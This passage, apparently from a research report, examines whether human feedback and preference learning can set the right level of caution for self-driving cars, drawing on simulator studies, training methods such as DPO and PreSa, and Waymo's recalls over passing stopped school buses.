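Riders are another source of feedback, but they may not want the same level of caution that they show as drivers. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) examined this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* with 15 students in a simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile route. In a later session, the students rode as passengers while the car repeated parts of the route in their own style, another student's style, an aggressive style and a defensive style. The researchers smoothed the recordings and changed the scenery so that students would not recognise their own driving. They calculated how defensive each style was from measures such as following distance and speed at junctions.

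On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), but most thought they were choosing their own. Their preferred style correlated strongly with the style they believed was theirs (r = 0.86), but that belief correlated only weakly with how they had actually driven (r = 0.40). Depending on the task, 46% to 67% of them failed to identify their own driving. One student said the car had left more room than they would have, although it was repeating their own manoeuvre.

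The preference for caution also varied with the situation, and was statistically significant in only two of the four tasks. In one of the other two, where a slowing car ahead forced a lane change, the average choice was bolder than the students' own driving. The overall p-value overstates the evidence because the test treated about 60 comparisons as independent, though only 15 people made them.

If the result holds more widely, a car that learns from how people drive will drive more boldly than one that learns from how the same people want to be driven. A developer couldn't learn from either method what crash rate those people accept. The students chose among a few styles in a simulator that didn't move, and nobody told them how often each style would lead to a crash.

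### How people weigh a small chance of harm

People may give a small risk too much weight even when they know the odds. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people online whether they would stop or accelerate at a yellow light. Accelerating meant a $500 ticket if the light turned red, while stopping meant a fine for returning a rental car late. The chance of a red light was either 95% or 5%. Participants saw the chance as a percentage, as a record of earlier cars (19 red lights for 380 cars), or not at all. They answered once with an eight-second limit and once without.

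Most participants chose to stop under every condition, including when the chance of a red light was 5% and accelerating had the better expected result. Carelessness alone does not explain this, because when one option was far better than the other, participants chose it in 93% of trials.

Kwon and colleagues explain the choices with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both probabilities and rewards. The model replaces a probability p with the weight

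w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more distortion. With γ = 0.6, chosen here as an illustration, a 5% chance gets a weight of 13% and a 95% chance gets 78%. A chance of one in 50,000 gets a weight of about one in 660, or 76 times its true size.

The model fitted to the choices at 5% indicated that participants overestimated the chance of a red light and undervalued the reward for running it. The choices alone can't firmly separate these explanations, because someone who exaggerates a 5% risk and someone who especially dislikes tickets will both stop. Similarly, a car may wait at a junction because it misjudges a risk or gives it the wrong weight. Some participants may also have stopped because running a red light is illegal and dangerous, whatever the fines.

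This ambiguity matters if a developer tries to learn the crash penalty from people's choices. Suppose people's decisions follow the formula with γ = 0.6, but the developer assumes they weigh probabilities correctly. The developer will infer a penalty that is 2.7 times too large from choices about a 5% risk and 76 times too large from choices about a risk of one in 50,000, so no single correction to the penalty would fix both.

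Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied such mistakes with simulated people whose biases and goals they knew. When the learning software treated a biased person as rational apart from random errors, its estimate of what the person valued could be worse than its initial guess. But when the software had the right model of the bias, many biases made behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. In small randomly generated problems, the exception was a distorted valuation of gains and losses based on prospect theory. The simulations show that a developer may need to know how raters are biased before using their choices, but they don't measure how large the problem is in driving.

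### Where people disagree with a rule-based score

Human judgement can still improve on a formula that ignores context. Song and colleagues looked for scenes where they expected a person to disagree with EPDMS, the extended NAVSIM score. Each test pair contained the path of the human driver who recorded the scene and an alternative from a fixed library. In 663 pairs, one path made more progress but strayed from the lane centre, perhaps to pass a stopped vehicle, while the other kept to its lane. In the other 503 pairs, both paths scored perfectly on everything except progress, and the human driver's path made less of it.

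The paper's main author labelled every test pair and preferred the human driver's path in 91.7% of the lane pairs and 60.4% of the progress pairs. EPDMS matched the labels in only 41.4% of all pairs. This figure is weak evidence about ordinary scenes, since the researchers selected pairs where they expected disagreement.

The progress pairs are the most relevant to caution. EPDMS always scores the faster path higher in these pairs because the two paths differ in nothing else it measures. The annotator preferred the slower path in about three-fifths of the pairs, where the human driver might have been leaving room or being courteous. In the other two-fifths, the annotator judged that the human driver had been too slow. Giving progress a smaller positive weight would not fix the disagreements, since the faster path would still score higher in every pair.

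Song and colleagues trained a vision-language model to predict the preferences, and its predictions matched 76.0% of the labels. A rule that always chose the human driver's path would have matched 78.2%. The model was not told which path was the human driver's, but it may have learned to recognise human driving rather than risk, because the researchers had automatically labelled the human driver's path as better in the lane pairs used for training.

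The labels also depend on one person's standards. The researchers discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge and did not measure whether other people would agree with the annotator. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched 82% of the labels on the progress pairs when it followed instructions based on the annotator's guideline. Written instructions can therefore capture much of the annotator's judgement, but another annotator might have written a different guideline.

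### Perceived risk inside and outside the car

A single rating can't show how long a danger lasted. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people, who watched short clips of an automated car on a motorway and rated the most dangerous moment in each. Suppose one six-second clip feels like an 8 out of 10 for one second and a 2 for the rest, while another feels like an 8 throughout. Both get an 8, although the perceived risk, added up second by second, is 18 for the first clip and 48 for the other.

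He and colleagues estimated how perceived risk rose and fell by combining the ratings with the timing of each manoeuvre and the typical shape of people's responses. They tested the method on nine events that 25 people had rated continuously in a simulator. The estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the continuous ratings. This shows that two measures of perceived risk agree, but not that either matches the probability of a crash.

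*Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (2025) warns that the risk a driver perceives may differ from the objective risk. A rating could closely match a substitute measure, such as time to collision, and still be a poor guide to how often people crash.

The same manoeuvre can also feel different to passengers and to people outside the vehicle. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) surveyed people online about an automated cart moving through a crowd. Respondents who took the passenger's view found it more dangerous for the cart to ask for a way through than to follow the flow of pedestrians (p < 0.001), and trusted it less when it asked. Those who took the pedestrian's view showed no significant preference. When the cart stopped completely, the passenger group felt safer than the pedestrian group by about 0.45 points on the rating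 scale (p < 0.05). A developer who asked only passengers might therefore overestimate how safe stopping is.

Other drivers may find hesitation hard to interpret. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), people drove near simulated automated cars that were merging into traffic. One participant complained that a car "didn't know what he wanted to do—accelerate or stop". Others mentioned abrupt speed changes and uneven acceleration. These comments describe a problem that a passenger may not notice, though we can't tell from them how often hesitation causes a crash.

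A planner can directly account for how other road users perceive risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) modelled the risk that each road user perceives and found that it generally differs from the risk the automated car perceives. When the car estimated that others found its motion predictable, the risk fell for everyone and the car could drive more assertively. The perceived risks are assumptions about people built into the model, because this was a planning study and not a survey.

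People also differ in what they expect of automated cars before they see one drive. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than drivers did, and in which people demanded much greater safety from automated vehicles than from human drivers. If a developer pools ratings from these groups, the resulting level of caution will depend partly on how many people from each group took part.

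## Does training on human feedback make caution better calibrated?

Training on human feedback can make a driving policy bolder or more cautious, but it may not bring the policy's risk to a chosen level. That depends partly on how much the training method can infer from people's answers. Even perfect judgments of every scene may not determine what crash rate is acceptable.

### How a choice becomes a number

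Most preference learning starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for how people choose between two options. If a rater places the values u(A) and u(B) on two driving clips, the probability of choosing A is

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))).

Only the difference between the two clips' values matters. The difference is zero if raters choose A half the time, ln 3 (about 1.1) if they choose it three times out of four, and about 4.6 if they choose it 99 times out of 100. Converting choice frequencies into a scale this way assumes that people disagree or slip more often when two clips are close in value.

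A developer can use the formula to train a reward model, a network that gives each moment of a clip a reward, so that each clip's total reward helps predict the raters' choices. RL then trains the policy to maximize this learned reward.

The formula doesn't specify what raters compare. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) describes two common assumptions. One is that raters compare the total reward in each clip. The other is that they compare regret, which is how far each action falls short of the best one available. A car that waits for a long stream of traffic collects little reward, but its regret is zero if no safe gap appeared. If raters mark the clip down for being slow and the software treats their ratings as measures of regret, the policy could learn that a justified wait was a mistake.

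### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and changes the policy directly. *DriveDPO* gives the standard loss for a preferred plan w and a rejected plan l:

L = −log σ(β [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))]).

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is a fixed copy of it from before this stage, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred plan and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22. With β = 0.1, it falls only to 0.63, so the policy has to move much further from π_ref to reach the same loss.

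The developer's choice of β can therefore matter as much as the ratings. Suppose a policy hesitates at a junction 90% of the time and goes 10% of the time, and raters prefer going in three comparisons out of four. If training fits those preferences exactly, the odds of going rise by a factor of 3^(1/β). With the same ratings, the car then goes 25% of the time if β = 1 and 99.98% of the time if β = 0.1.

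When raters all agree, the loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as the gap between the two plans widens. The final policy therefore depends on when training stops and on any extra penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The loss depends only on the gap. If the preferred plan's probability falls from 10% to 8% while the rejected plan's falls from 10% to 2%, the loss still falls, even though a tenth of the policy's probability has moved to plans that nobody compared.

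### What comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose raters see three kinds of drive: quick and safe, slow and safe, and one that ends in a crash. They always prefer quick to slow, and slow to a crash. Give the quick drive a value of 10 and the slow one a value of 9. If c is the value of a crash, driving quickly is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash is below

(10 − 9) / (10 − c).

With c = 0, the car should accept a crash chance of up to 10%. With c = −9,990, it should accept no more than 1 in 10,000. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a developer can't learn from them which policy the raters would want, no matter how many are collected. Knowing that raters prefer a safe, finished drive to a crash doesn't show how much delay they think is worth accepting to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of a crash.

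In principle, the Bradley-Terry model can recover the missing distances from how often people make the less common choice, but it can't do so for crashes. If the slow drive is 1 unit worse than a drive without delay, a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires a crash to be 9,999 units worse than the slow drive. Under the formula, a rater would then choose the crash with a probability of about e^(−9,999), so nobody will ever observe that choice. If raters never choose the crash in 10,000 comparisons, the data show with 95% confidence only that the difference is more than about 8 units. A million such comparisons would raise that lower bound to about 13.

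A single misclick can determine the learned penalty for a crash. Suppose raters choose the quick drive over the slow one 73% of the time, which gives a difference of 1 in fitted reward. They choose the slow drive over the crash in 999 comparisons out of 1,000, and the one exception is a misclick. The fitted difference between the slow drive and the crash is then ln 999, or 6.9, so the expected learned reward is higher for driving quickly even when the chance of a crash is 12%.

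These examples assume that raters see how each drive ends. If they see only planned paths, their choices depend on both how dangerous they think each path is and how much risk they accept, as in the yellow-light experiment, so a developer can't tell which of the two the policy is learning.

To learn the exchange rate, a developer would have to ask people about it, for example whether a single crash is worse than 10,000 drives that each take ten seconds longer, a total delay of about 28 hours. The answers might still vary with the wording, and Kwon and colleagues' work suggests that people would give too much weight to the same risk if they saw it as a small percentage. The developer could instead set the exchange rate separately and use comparisons only for what people can judge from a clip, such as whether a car left a cyclist enough room.

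### Learning from takeovers

Feedback from takeovers is easier to collect because safety drivers and owners produce it in ordinary use. When a person takes control, the developer can train the policy to imitate what the person did next, or use the person's path as the preferred plan and the policy's own as the rejected one. The developer can also penalize each takeover to train the policy to cause fewer of them.

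All three methods depend on when people step in. A driver who expects a collision has to act at once, while a driver whose car is hesitating can wait to see whether it moves. Suppose that in 1,000 drives a policy is too bold 10 times and too hesitant 100 times. If drivers step in for 90% of the bold moments and 10% of the hesitant ones, the log will contain 9 takeovers for boldness and 10 for hesitation. The policy will look balanced, although it is too hesitant ten times as often as it is too bold. If the developer also treats driving without a takeover as acceptable, 90 of the 100 hesitations become examples of good driving.

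It is unclear whether drivers really respond this unevenly to bold and hesitant driving. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) sorted takeovers into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", but did not report how many fell into each. Even those counts would leave out the bold or hesitant moments when drivers did not take over. To measure the bias, a developer could have observers mark every bold or hesitant moment in a set of recordings, then check what share of each kind led to a takeover.

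A takeover also hides what the policy would have done. If the driver brakes two seconds before a possible collision, the car might have braked on its own a moment later. A nervous driver who steps in early can therefore make the policy more cautious in places where it was already safe. Replaying the scene in a simulator can recover some of the missing outcomes if the simulated road users behave realistically.

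### Feedback from people

#### Teaching a bolder style

Li and colleagues used takeovers to find scenes where driving style matters, such as overtaking through the opposite lane. They then searched a large body of driving data for similar scenes and collected 4,489 clips of "aggressive" human driving. Their method, TrajHF, fine-tunes a policy already trained on up to 6 million samples of ordinary driving. The policy generates eight plans for each scene, and a plan gets less reward the farther it is from the human's path, measured by both the average distance and the distance between endpoints.

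The method uses people's judgement to choose clips, then rewards the policy for staying close to the aggressive driver's path. Despite its name, it doesn't train on comparisons. As in ordinary imitation learning, the reward doesn't depend on whether leaving the human's path is dangerous.

Five professional annotators compared the policies on 199 test clips without knowing which policy had produced which plan. The researchers had picked clips in which the original policy departed clearly from the aggressive style. The annotators judged that the TrajHF policy matched that style at least as well as the original in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for a policy trained by further imitation of the same clips. Both figures include ties, so they overstate how often each policy matched it better than the original.

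The feedback clearly changed the policy's style. In one example, the original policy stayed behind vulnerable road users, while the fine-tuned one moved into the opposite lane to pass them as a vehicle approached in that lane. Li and colleagues describe this as more aggressive and efficient. The overtake may have been competent or unsafe, and the preference tests include no collision rate that would show which. The tests also measure progress only indirectly, through the style ratings and the distance from the human's path.

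TrajHF's PDMS of 94.0 on NAVSIM shows that the design can plan well on that benchmark, but not how much risk the aggressive version takes. Li and colleagues report the score separately from the preference tests, for a model that they pretrained without the company's own driving data. At test time, that model also generated 100 candidate plans and filtered out unsuitable ones.

Fine-tuning also made the policy's plans less varied. On the aggressive test clips, a measure of diversity fell from 0.36 to 0.26, while the average distance from the human's path fell from 1.49 to 1.12. Lowering the weight on staying close to the original policy generally strengthened both effects. A developer can therefore use this weight to adjust how far the policy moves towards the bolder style, but the weight does not correspond to a particular level of risk.

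#### Asking about safety separately

When raters give one overall preference between two clips, their answer mixes safety with progress. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026), raters instead say which clip does the task better and whether each one is safe, so they can rate a clip as the better drive and still mark it unsafe.

The method, PreSa, learns from the task comparisons in much the same way as DPO. For safety, it gives each clip a score based on how much more likely the new policy makes the clip's actions than the original policy did. It compares this score with the average over all clips and converts the difference into a probability:

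P(correct label) = σ(y × (score − average score)),

where y is 1 for a safe clip and −1 for an unsafe one. Training fits the task comparisons while keeping the average of this probability at or above a threshold δ. A multiplier enforces the threshold, as in constrained RL.

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa with human labels on simulated intersections and U-turns. Evaluators who did not know which method produced a drive judged whether it was safe and how well the car did the task. The baselines were a policy trained on one overall preference per pair and a method that first learns separate models of reward and cost. Task ratings are relative to PreSa.

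| Training | Intersection: safe drives | Intersection: task rating | U-turn: safe drives | U-turn: task rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labels (PreSa) | 87% | 1.00 | 83% | 1.00 |
| One overall preference | 80% | 0.95 | 73% | 0.87 |
| Learned reward and cost models | 70% | 0.92 | 55% | 0.82 |

Training on separate labels improved both safety and task ratings, so hesitation evidently does not explain the safer policy's result. But the evaluation used ten drives per method across three training runs. Even if that means 30 drives for each task, the policy's lead at the intersection over the one trained on overall preference is about two drives, which could easily be chance. Its lead over the learned reward and cost models is larger. None of the policies was close to safe enough for the road, since evaluators judged about one PreSa drive in seven unsafe.

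#### Asking for reasons

Another way to separate safety from progress is to ask raters why they prefer a clip. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) does this in a car-racing game. A person first drives inside a learned simulator and deliberately visits unsafe states. They then compare pairs of short clips from those drives and say whether safety was the reason for a choice, for example because the car drove on grass or hit another car.

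The reason for a preference changes the training label. If both clips are safe, the preferred one might get a label of 0.75, while a clip preferred because the other was unsafe gets 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.75 corresponds to a difference in reward of 1.1. No finite difference corresponds to a label of 1, so training keeps pushing the two clips' rewards further apart. If the developer used 0.99 instead, the difference would be 4.6.

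These numbers come from the developer. Suppose the label is 0.75 for preferring a quick drive to a slow one and 0.99 for preferring a slow drive to a crash. A reward model that fits both exactly will give the quick drive the higher expected reward whenever its chance of a crash is below 19%. The software can use the raters' reasons to identify which comparisons concern safety, but raters still haven't said how much delay they would accept to avoid a crash.

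Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a proof that their labels make the reward model prioritise safety. It shows that safety comparisons change the model more during training when its predictions are uncertain, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit on how often the car crashes. In the version with a single safety reason, two unsafe clips get a neutral label of 0.5, even if one shows a wheel on the grass and the other a collision. The version with several reasons can rank such clips by severity.

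In tests with real users, the reasons significantly improved safety or the aspect of it that users had prioritised, but sometimes reduced performance or other aspects of safety. The method also collects examples of failure without endangering a real car. The researchers recommend training the simulator on past failures or controlled unsafe drives, as well as safe ones, to make it realistic enough.

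### Feedback from rules and simulated raters

#### Preferences from a benchmark score

Many preference labels in this literature come from software. In *DriveDPO*, the policy samples 1,024 plans for each scene from a fixed set of 8,192. For the preferred plan, the software selects the one with the best combination of PDMS and closeness to the human's path. For the rejected plan, it selects the one nearest the human's path among those with a PDMS below 0.3, so that the policy learns to avoid dangerous plans that look like human driving.

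The table compares this way of choosing pairs with a simpler one, which uses the plans with the highest and lowest combined scores.

| Training | Collisions (NC) | Road (DAC) | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| DPO, best and worst plans | 98.4 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| DPO, dangerous plans near the human's | 98.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

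The better pairs improved safety without reducing progress. If each lost collision point represents a full collision, the policy had about 70 fewer collisions over the 12,000 test scenes. The simpler pairs gave almost the same collision score but reduced progress by half a point. The differences in progress are small, but they suggest that the choice of examples can affect caution even when the scoring rule stays the same.

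The rejection rule is also lopsided, because it can reject a plan for hitting a car but not for waiting needlessly. A plan to stand still can score 0.58 on PDMS if it gets full marks for time to collision and comfort, which is well above the 0.3 cutoff for rejection. Training discourages hesitation only because the preferred plan usually makes more progress and because the earlier loss, based on PDMS and human driving, still applies.

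In the stage before DPO, a policy trained only on PDMS had a progress score of 85.9 and a collision score of 95.3. Adding closeness to the human's path lowered progress to 84.0 but raised the collision score to 97.9. A policy trained only on human driving had a similar collision score, 97.6, but a progress score of just 77.5. Imitation therefore reduced some of the risk-taking that the PDMS rules encouraged, without any human ratings of plans.

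The complete method also finished 30.6% of routes without a violation on Bench2Drive, while the best earlier method in the comparison finished 30.0%. *DriveDPO* doesn't report how the policy performed there without DPO, so these results can't show whether the preference stage helped in closed-loop driving.

#### Pooling different people's preferences

Passengers, cyclists and other drivers who give feedback may disagree about speed but agree about crashes. Lin and Brown model this with a reward that has a personal part and a shared penalty, K, for each unsafe action. They prove that if K is more than twice the largest personal reward a driving clip can receive, everyone ranks every safe clip above every unsafe one. With enough data, a single reward model will learn that ranking.

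The proof also illustrates that rankings don't determine the size of a penalty. If a clip has 100 steps and each is worth at most 1 point, penalties of 201 and 1 million give the same ranking of safe and unsafe clips. A developer who adds the learned reward to a separate reward for progress therefore still has to choose the weight on each.

Lin and Brown tested this on six simulated robot tasks, using software in place of human raters. In the table, a task reward of 1 equals the reward of a method given the true safety penalty, and a cost of 1 equals the cost of a policy that ignores safety.

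| Training | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus learned reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combining learned behaviours, two versions | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |

Adding the learned reward removed most of the violations but also reduced task performance, and the balance changed sharply with the weights. Lin and Brown's alternative first learns a range of behaviours that different raters prefer. A second policy then chooses among them to maximise the task reward alone. These behaviours already avoid what everyone considers unsafe, so the developer doesn't have to weigh a learned safety reward against progress.

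The mix of raters can also change how cautious the pooled reward is. In one test, all the simulated raters avoided unsafe areas, but those who preferred a speed of 0 to a speed of 5 supplied ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward correctly favoured safe clips, but also the majority's preferred speed. A policy trained on such a reward could become slow because most raters preferred driving slowly, even if none of them thought the higher speed was dangerous. The alternative method was much less sensitive to this imbalance. None of the tests involved road traffic.

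#### Why one label for everything can stop the car

Gong and colleagues also generated labels from the true rewards and costs of 10,000 pairs of clips per task, which let them test PreSa on many more tasks. Nine of these involved driving a car in the simulator MetaDrive. One baseline merged the two kinds of answer by marking a clip as good only if it was both safe and the preferred clip in its pair. The resulting policy incurred 9% of the permitted cost but earned a reward of about zero, on a scale where 1 is the best in the data. PreSa, which kept the answers separate, incurred 51% of the permitted cost and earned 0.32. According to Gong and colleagues, the baseline's reward was low because many of the clips it marked as good were safe but achieved little, and were only slightly better than the clips they were paired with.

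Removing every task comparison in which the preferred clip was unsafe didn't help either. On eight other simulated robot tasks, this lowered the average reward from 0.41 to 0.05 and raised the average cost from 0.81 to 1.77 times the limit. An unsafe clip can still contain useful information about how to do the task.

Errors in the safety labels can cause a policy to exceed its cost limit. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels raised PreSa's cost from 0.09 to 1.49 times the limit in one task, and from 0.72 to 1.41 times in another. Hindsight bias would be harder to deal with than random errors, because it could push many labels in the same direction.

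### Measured risk against a stated limit

PreSa's tests with generated labels come closest to checking calibration, because each task has a stated limit on cost. PreSa's cost was between 35% and 67% of the limit in all nine driving tasks. An RL method with access to the true rewards and costs averaged 80% of the limit and earned more reward (0.42 compared with 0.32), but it exceeded the limit in two tasks.

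PreSa did better when judged against a limit that must not be exceeded. Judged against a target level of risk, it was too cautious, since it left about half of the permitted cost unused. One likely reason is how the researchers divided the limit among clips. Suppose a 1,000-step drive is allowed a total cost of 20, so each 50-step clip is allowed a cost of 1. If one clip has a cost of 5 and the rest have none, the drive is well within its limit, but that clip is still labeled unsafe.

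Gong and colleagues also changed the limit and retrained PreSa. Multiplying each normalised result by its limit gives the approximate cost the policies incurred in four robot tasks.

| Task | Limit of 10 | Limit of 20 | Limit of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, running | 0.4 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Ball, circling | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Drone, running | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Drone, circling | 13.4 | 11.0 | 11.6 |

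The actual cost did not follow the limit closely. The circling drone's behaviour hardly changed as the limit rose, and its cost exceeded the strictest limit but was less than a third of the loosest. The labels partly explain this, because quadrupling the limit raised the share of clips labelled safe only from 23% to 29%. A yes-or-no label shows where the limit is only when the clip's cost is near it, so a policy learns little about the limit from a dataset with few borderline clips.

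The threshold δ changes how cautious PreSa is. For the circling drone, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered the average cost from 2.21 to 0.72 times the limit and the reward from 0.60 to 0.54. But δ is a threshold on how well the policy's probabilities fit the labels, not on how often the policy causes harm. At δ = 0.85 the average cost was still 13% over the limit, so a developer would have to find the right value by testing.

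Gong and colleagues prove that the average fit to the labels on new clips will be close to the average on the training clips. The proof assumes that both sets come from the same source, so it doesn't cover distribution shift. The bound is also loose by the standards of road safety. With 20,000 clips and 95% confidence, one of its two error terms alone is about 0.01, 100 times as large as a 1-in-10,000 risk.

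There is no evidence yet that human feedback reliably produces the right amount of caution. None of these studies trained a road-driving policy on human feedback and then compared its measured crash risk with a preset target. Human feedback has made policies bolder when developers chose bold examples, and asking people about safety separately may have made policies safer without making them slower.

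To test this directly, researchers would state a crash rate first, train the policy on human feedback, and run it in reactive simulated traffic until it had crashed often enough to measure its actual rate. They would also have to report results from rare scenes separately and measure the delay to other road users.

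## What has driving on public roads shown about setting caution?

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used to run cars that annoyed other drivers by hesitating. It deliberately made them more assertive, and within a year of confirming the change it had filed five safety recalls. Nobody has shown that the change caused any of the incidents behind the recalls, even though the sequence looks like a move from too much caution to too much risk. The filings describe several different faults, some in what the software recognised and others in what it prioritised. They describe how the cars behaved but not how Waymo trained them, so they can't show whether human feedback played any part.

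A recall of this kind rarely takes cars off the road. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that American law requires a manufacturer to notify the regulator, NHTSA, of any safety defect, even one it has already repaired. Waymo owns the cars and usually repairs them with a software update.

### From deference to assertiveness

Katherine Bindley, who covered the change for the Wall Street Journal, recalled in a WUKY interview, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, that when an older Waymo car and a human driver reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the human go. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* recounts more serious complaints from emergency officials and politicians in San Francisco, who grew angry as the cars repeatedly blocked first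 responders and held up traffic.

Some of these blockages had little to do with caution. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes how six Waymo cars got stuck at a closed freeway ramp on 16 April 2024. One car, on its way back to the depot, had pulled over in an area blocked by cones, and other Waymos and several human drivers followed it in. The first car stayed there because its only other route was the freeway, which Waymo's operating rules then allowed only with a human driver aboard. To anyone stuck behind the cars, this would have looked like excess caution. It took up to half an hour to clear the lanes.

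The deferential cars could also take too much risk without detecting it. Between 2022 and 2024, they had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers, which led to a recall of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. NBC Washington attributes the crashes to software that sometimes failed to detect thin or semi-stationary objects.

In December 2025, eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* reported that Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, had confirmed the effort to make the cars more "confidently assertive". He called it "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", given how busy the city gets. The company also told Bindley that cars which are too passive can disrupt traffic. These reasons concern Waymo's growth and other drivers' time, not whether the old software overestimated danger, which suggests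 that the change was mainly one of risk attitude. However, better predictions of when other drivers will yield could also make a car more assertive.

Bindley found that a Waymo that reached a stop first had become more likely to go first, and that people had seen the cars change lanes without signalling. Waymo says it designs the cars to respect the rules of the road. According to eWeek, it also accepts some trade-offs, such as briefly crossing a double yellow line to avoid obstructing traffic.

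In one widely reported case, a driverless car made an illegal U-turn in San Bruno, California, in front of police officers who were looking for drunk drivers. Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025) reports that the officers couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver, so they told the company about the "glitch". The turn is poor evidence about assertiveness because a car could make it either by missing the sign or by giving the sign too little weight.

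### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, videos showed Waymo cars failing to do so. NHTSA says it opened its first investigation after a car came out of a side street, passed close to children getting off a bus, and turned left across the front of the bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, the district wrote, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta reported six cases between May and November, with no injuries, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

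NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December 2025, gives the company's explanation. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to let it through.

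This error had both of the causes that this report treats separately. The software misjudged whether the car was blocking the bus, not how much harm passing it could do. That mistake could lead the car to pass the bus only because the software ranked getting out of the way above staying still. Waymo changed the ranking, so a car should now stay put even if it wrongly concludes that it is blocking the bus.

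The faulty rule was meant to prevent a form of excess caution, so this is the closest link in the record between reducing obstruction and breaking a safety rule. But the rule was older than the August release, and the filing attributes the new behaviour to the change in prediction, without mentioning assertiveness. The filing also may not explain every case. It dates the first known event to 22 September, but Atlanta's count begins in May, and any violation before the August release must have had another cause.

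#### Whether the repair worked

Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November 2025. Austin ISD counted five violations after Waymo assured it in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, but some of those cars may not yet have had the software. Violations after 17 November are a better test. The Washington Times (2025) reported on 12 December that Austin officials had pointed to at least three more. At 1.5 violations a week, we would expect about five between those dates. If the rate had not changed, three or fewer would still occur by chance about a fifth of the time, so the early figures are weak evidence of any improvement.

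The district asked Waymo to suspend service during the hours when buses were busiest. Waymo declined and disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. The company said that its updated cars performed better than human drivers around school buses, and its safety board had looked at how often people pass the buses illegally. The district wanted the cars to comply with the law, so part of the dispute is about which standard they should meet.

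A later incident shows how low the human standard can be. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal investigator, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, all driven by people, also passed the bus.

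According to the preliminary account, the car stopped, requested help, and received a wrong answer. Nothing in the account suggests that the car failed to detect the bus or underestimated the danger. The answer was a kind of human feedback, given during a drive rather than during training, and it made the car less cautious when its initial caution had been right.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a past recall fixed the defect. The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving robots, gives the date in *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the reported violations took place after Waymo said it had finished the repair. This shows that the problem continued, but not that the repair had no effect, because the period after it was much longer. If there were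 15 violations in the nine weeks before the repair was complete and 16 in the next 30 weeks of school, most would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate had fallen by two-thirds.

Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Schools were on summer break for part of that period, and a violation can lead to a citation only if somebody records it.

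#### A child near a school

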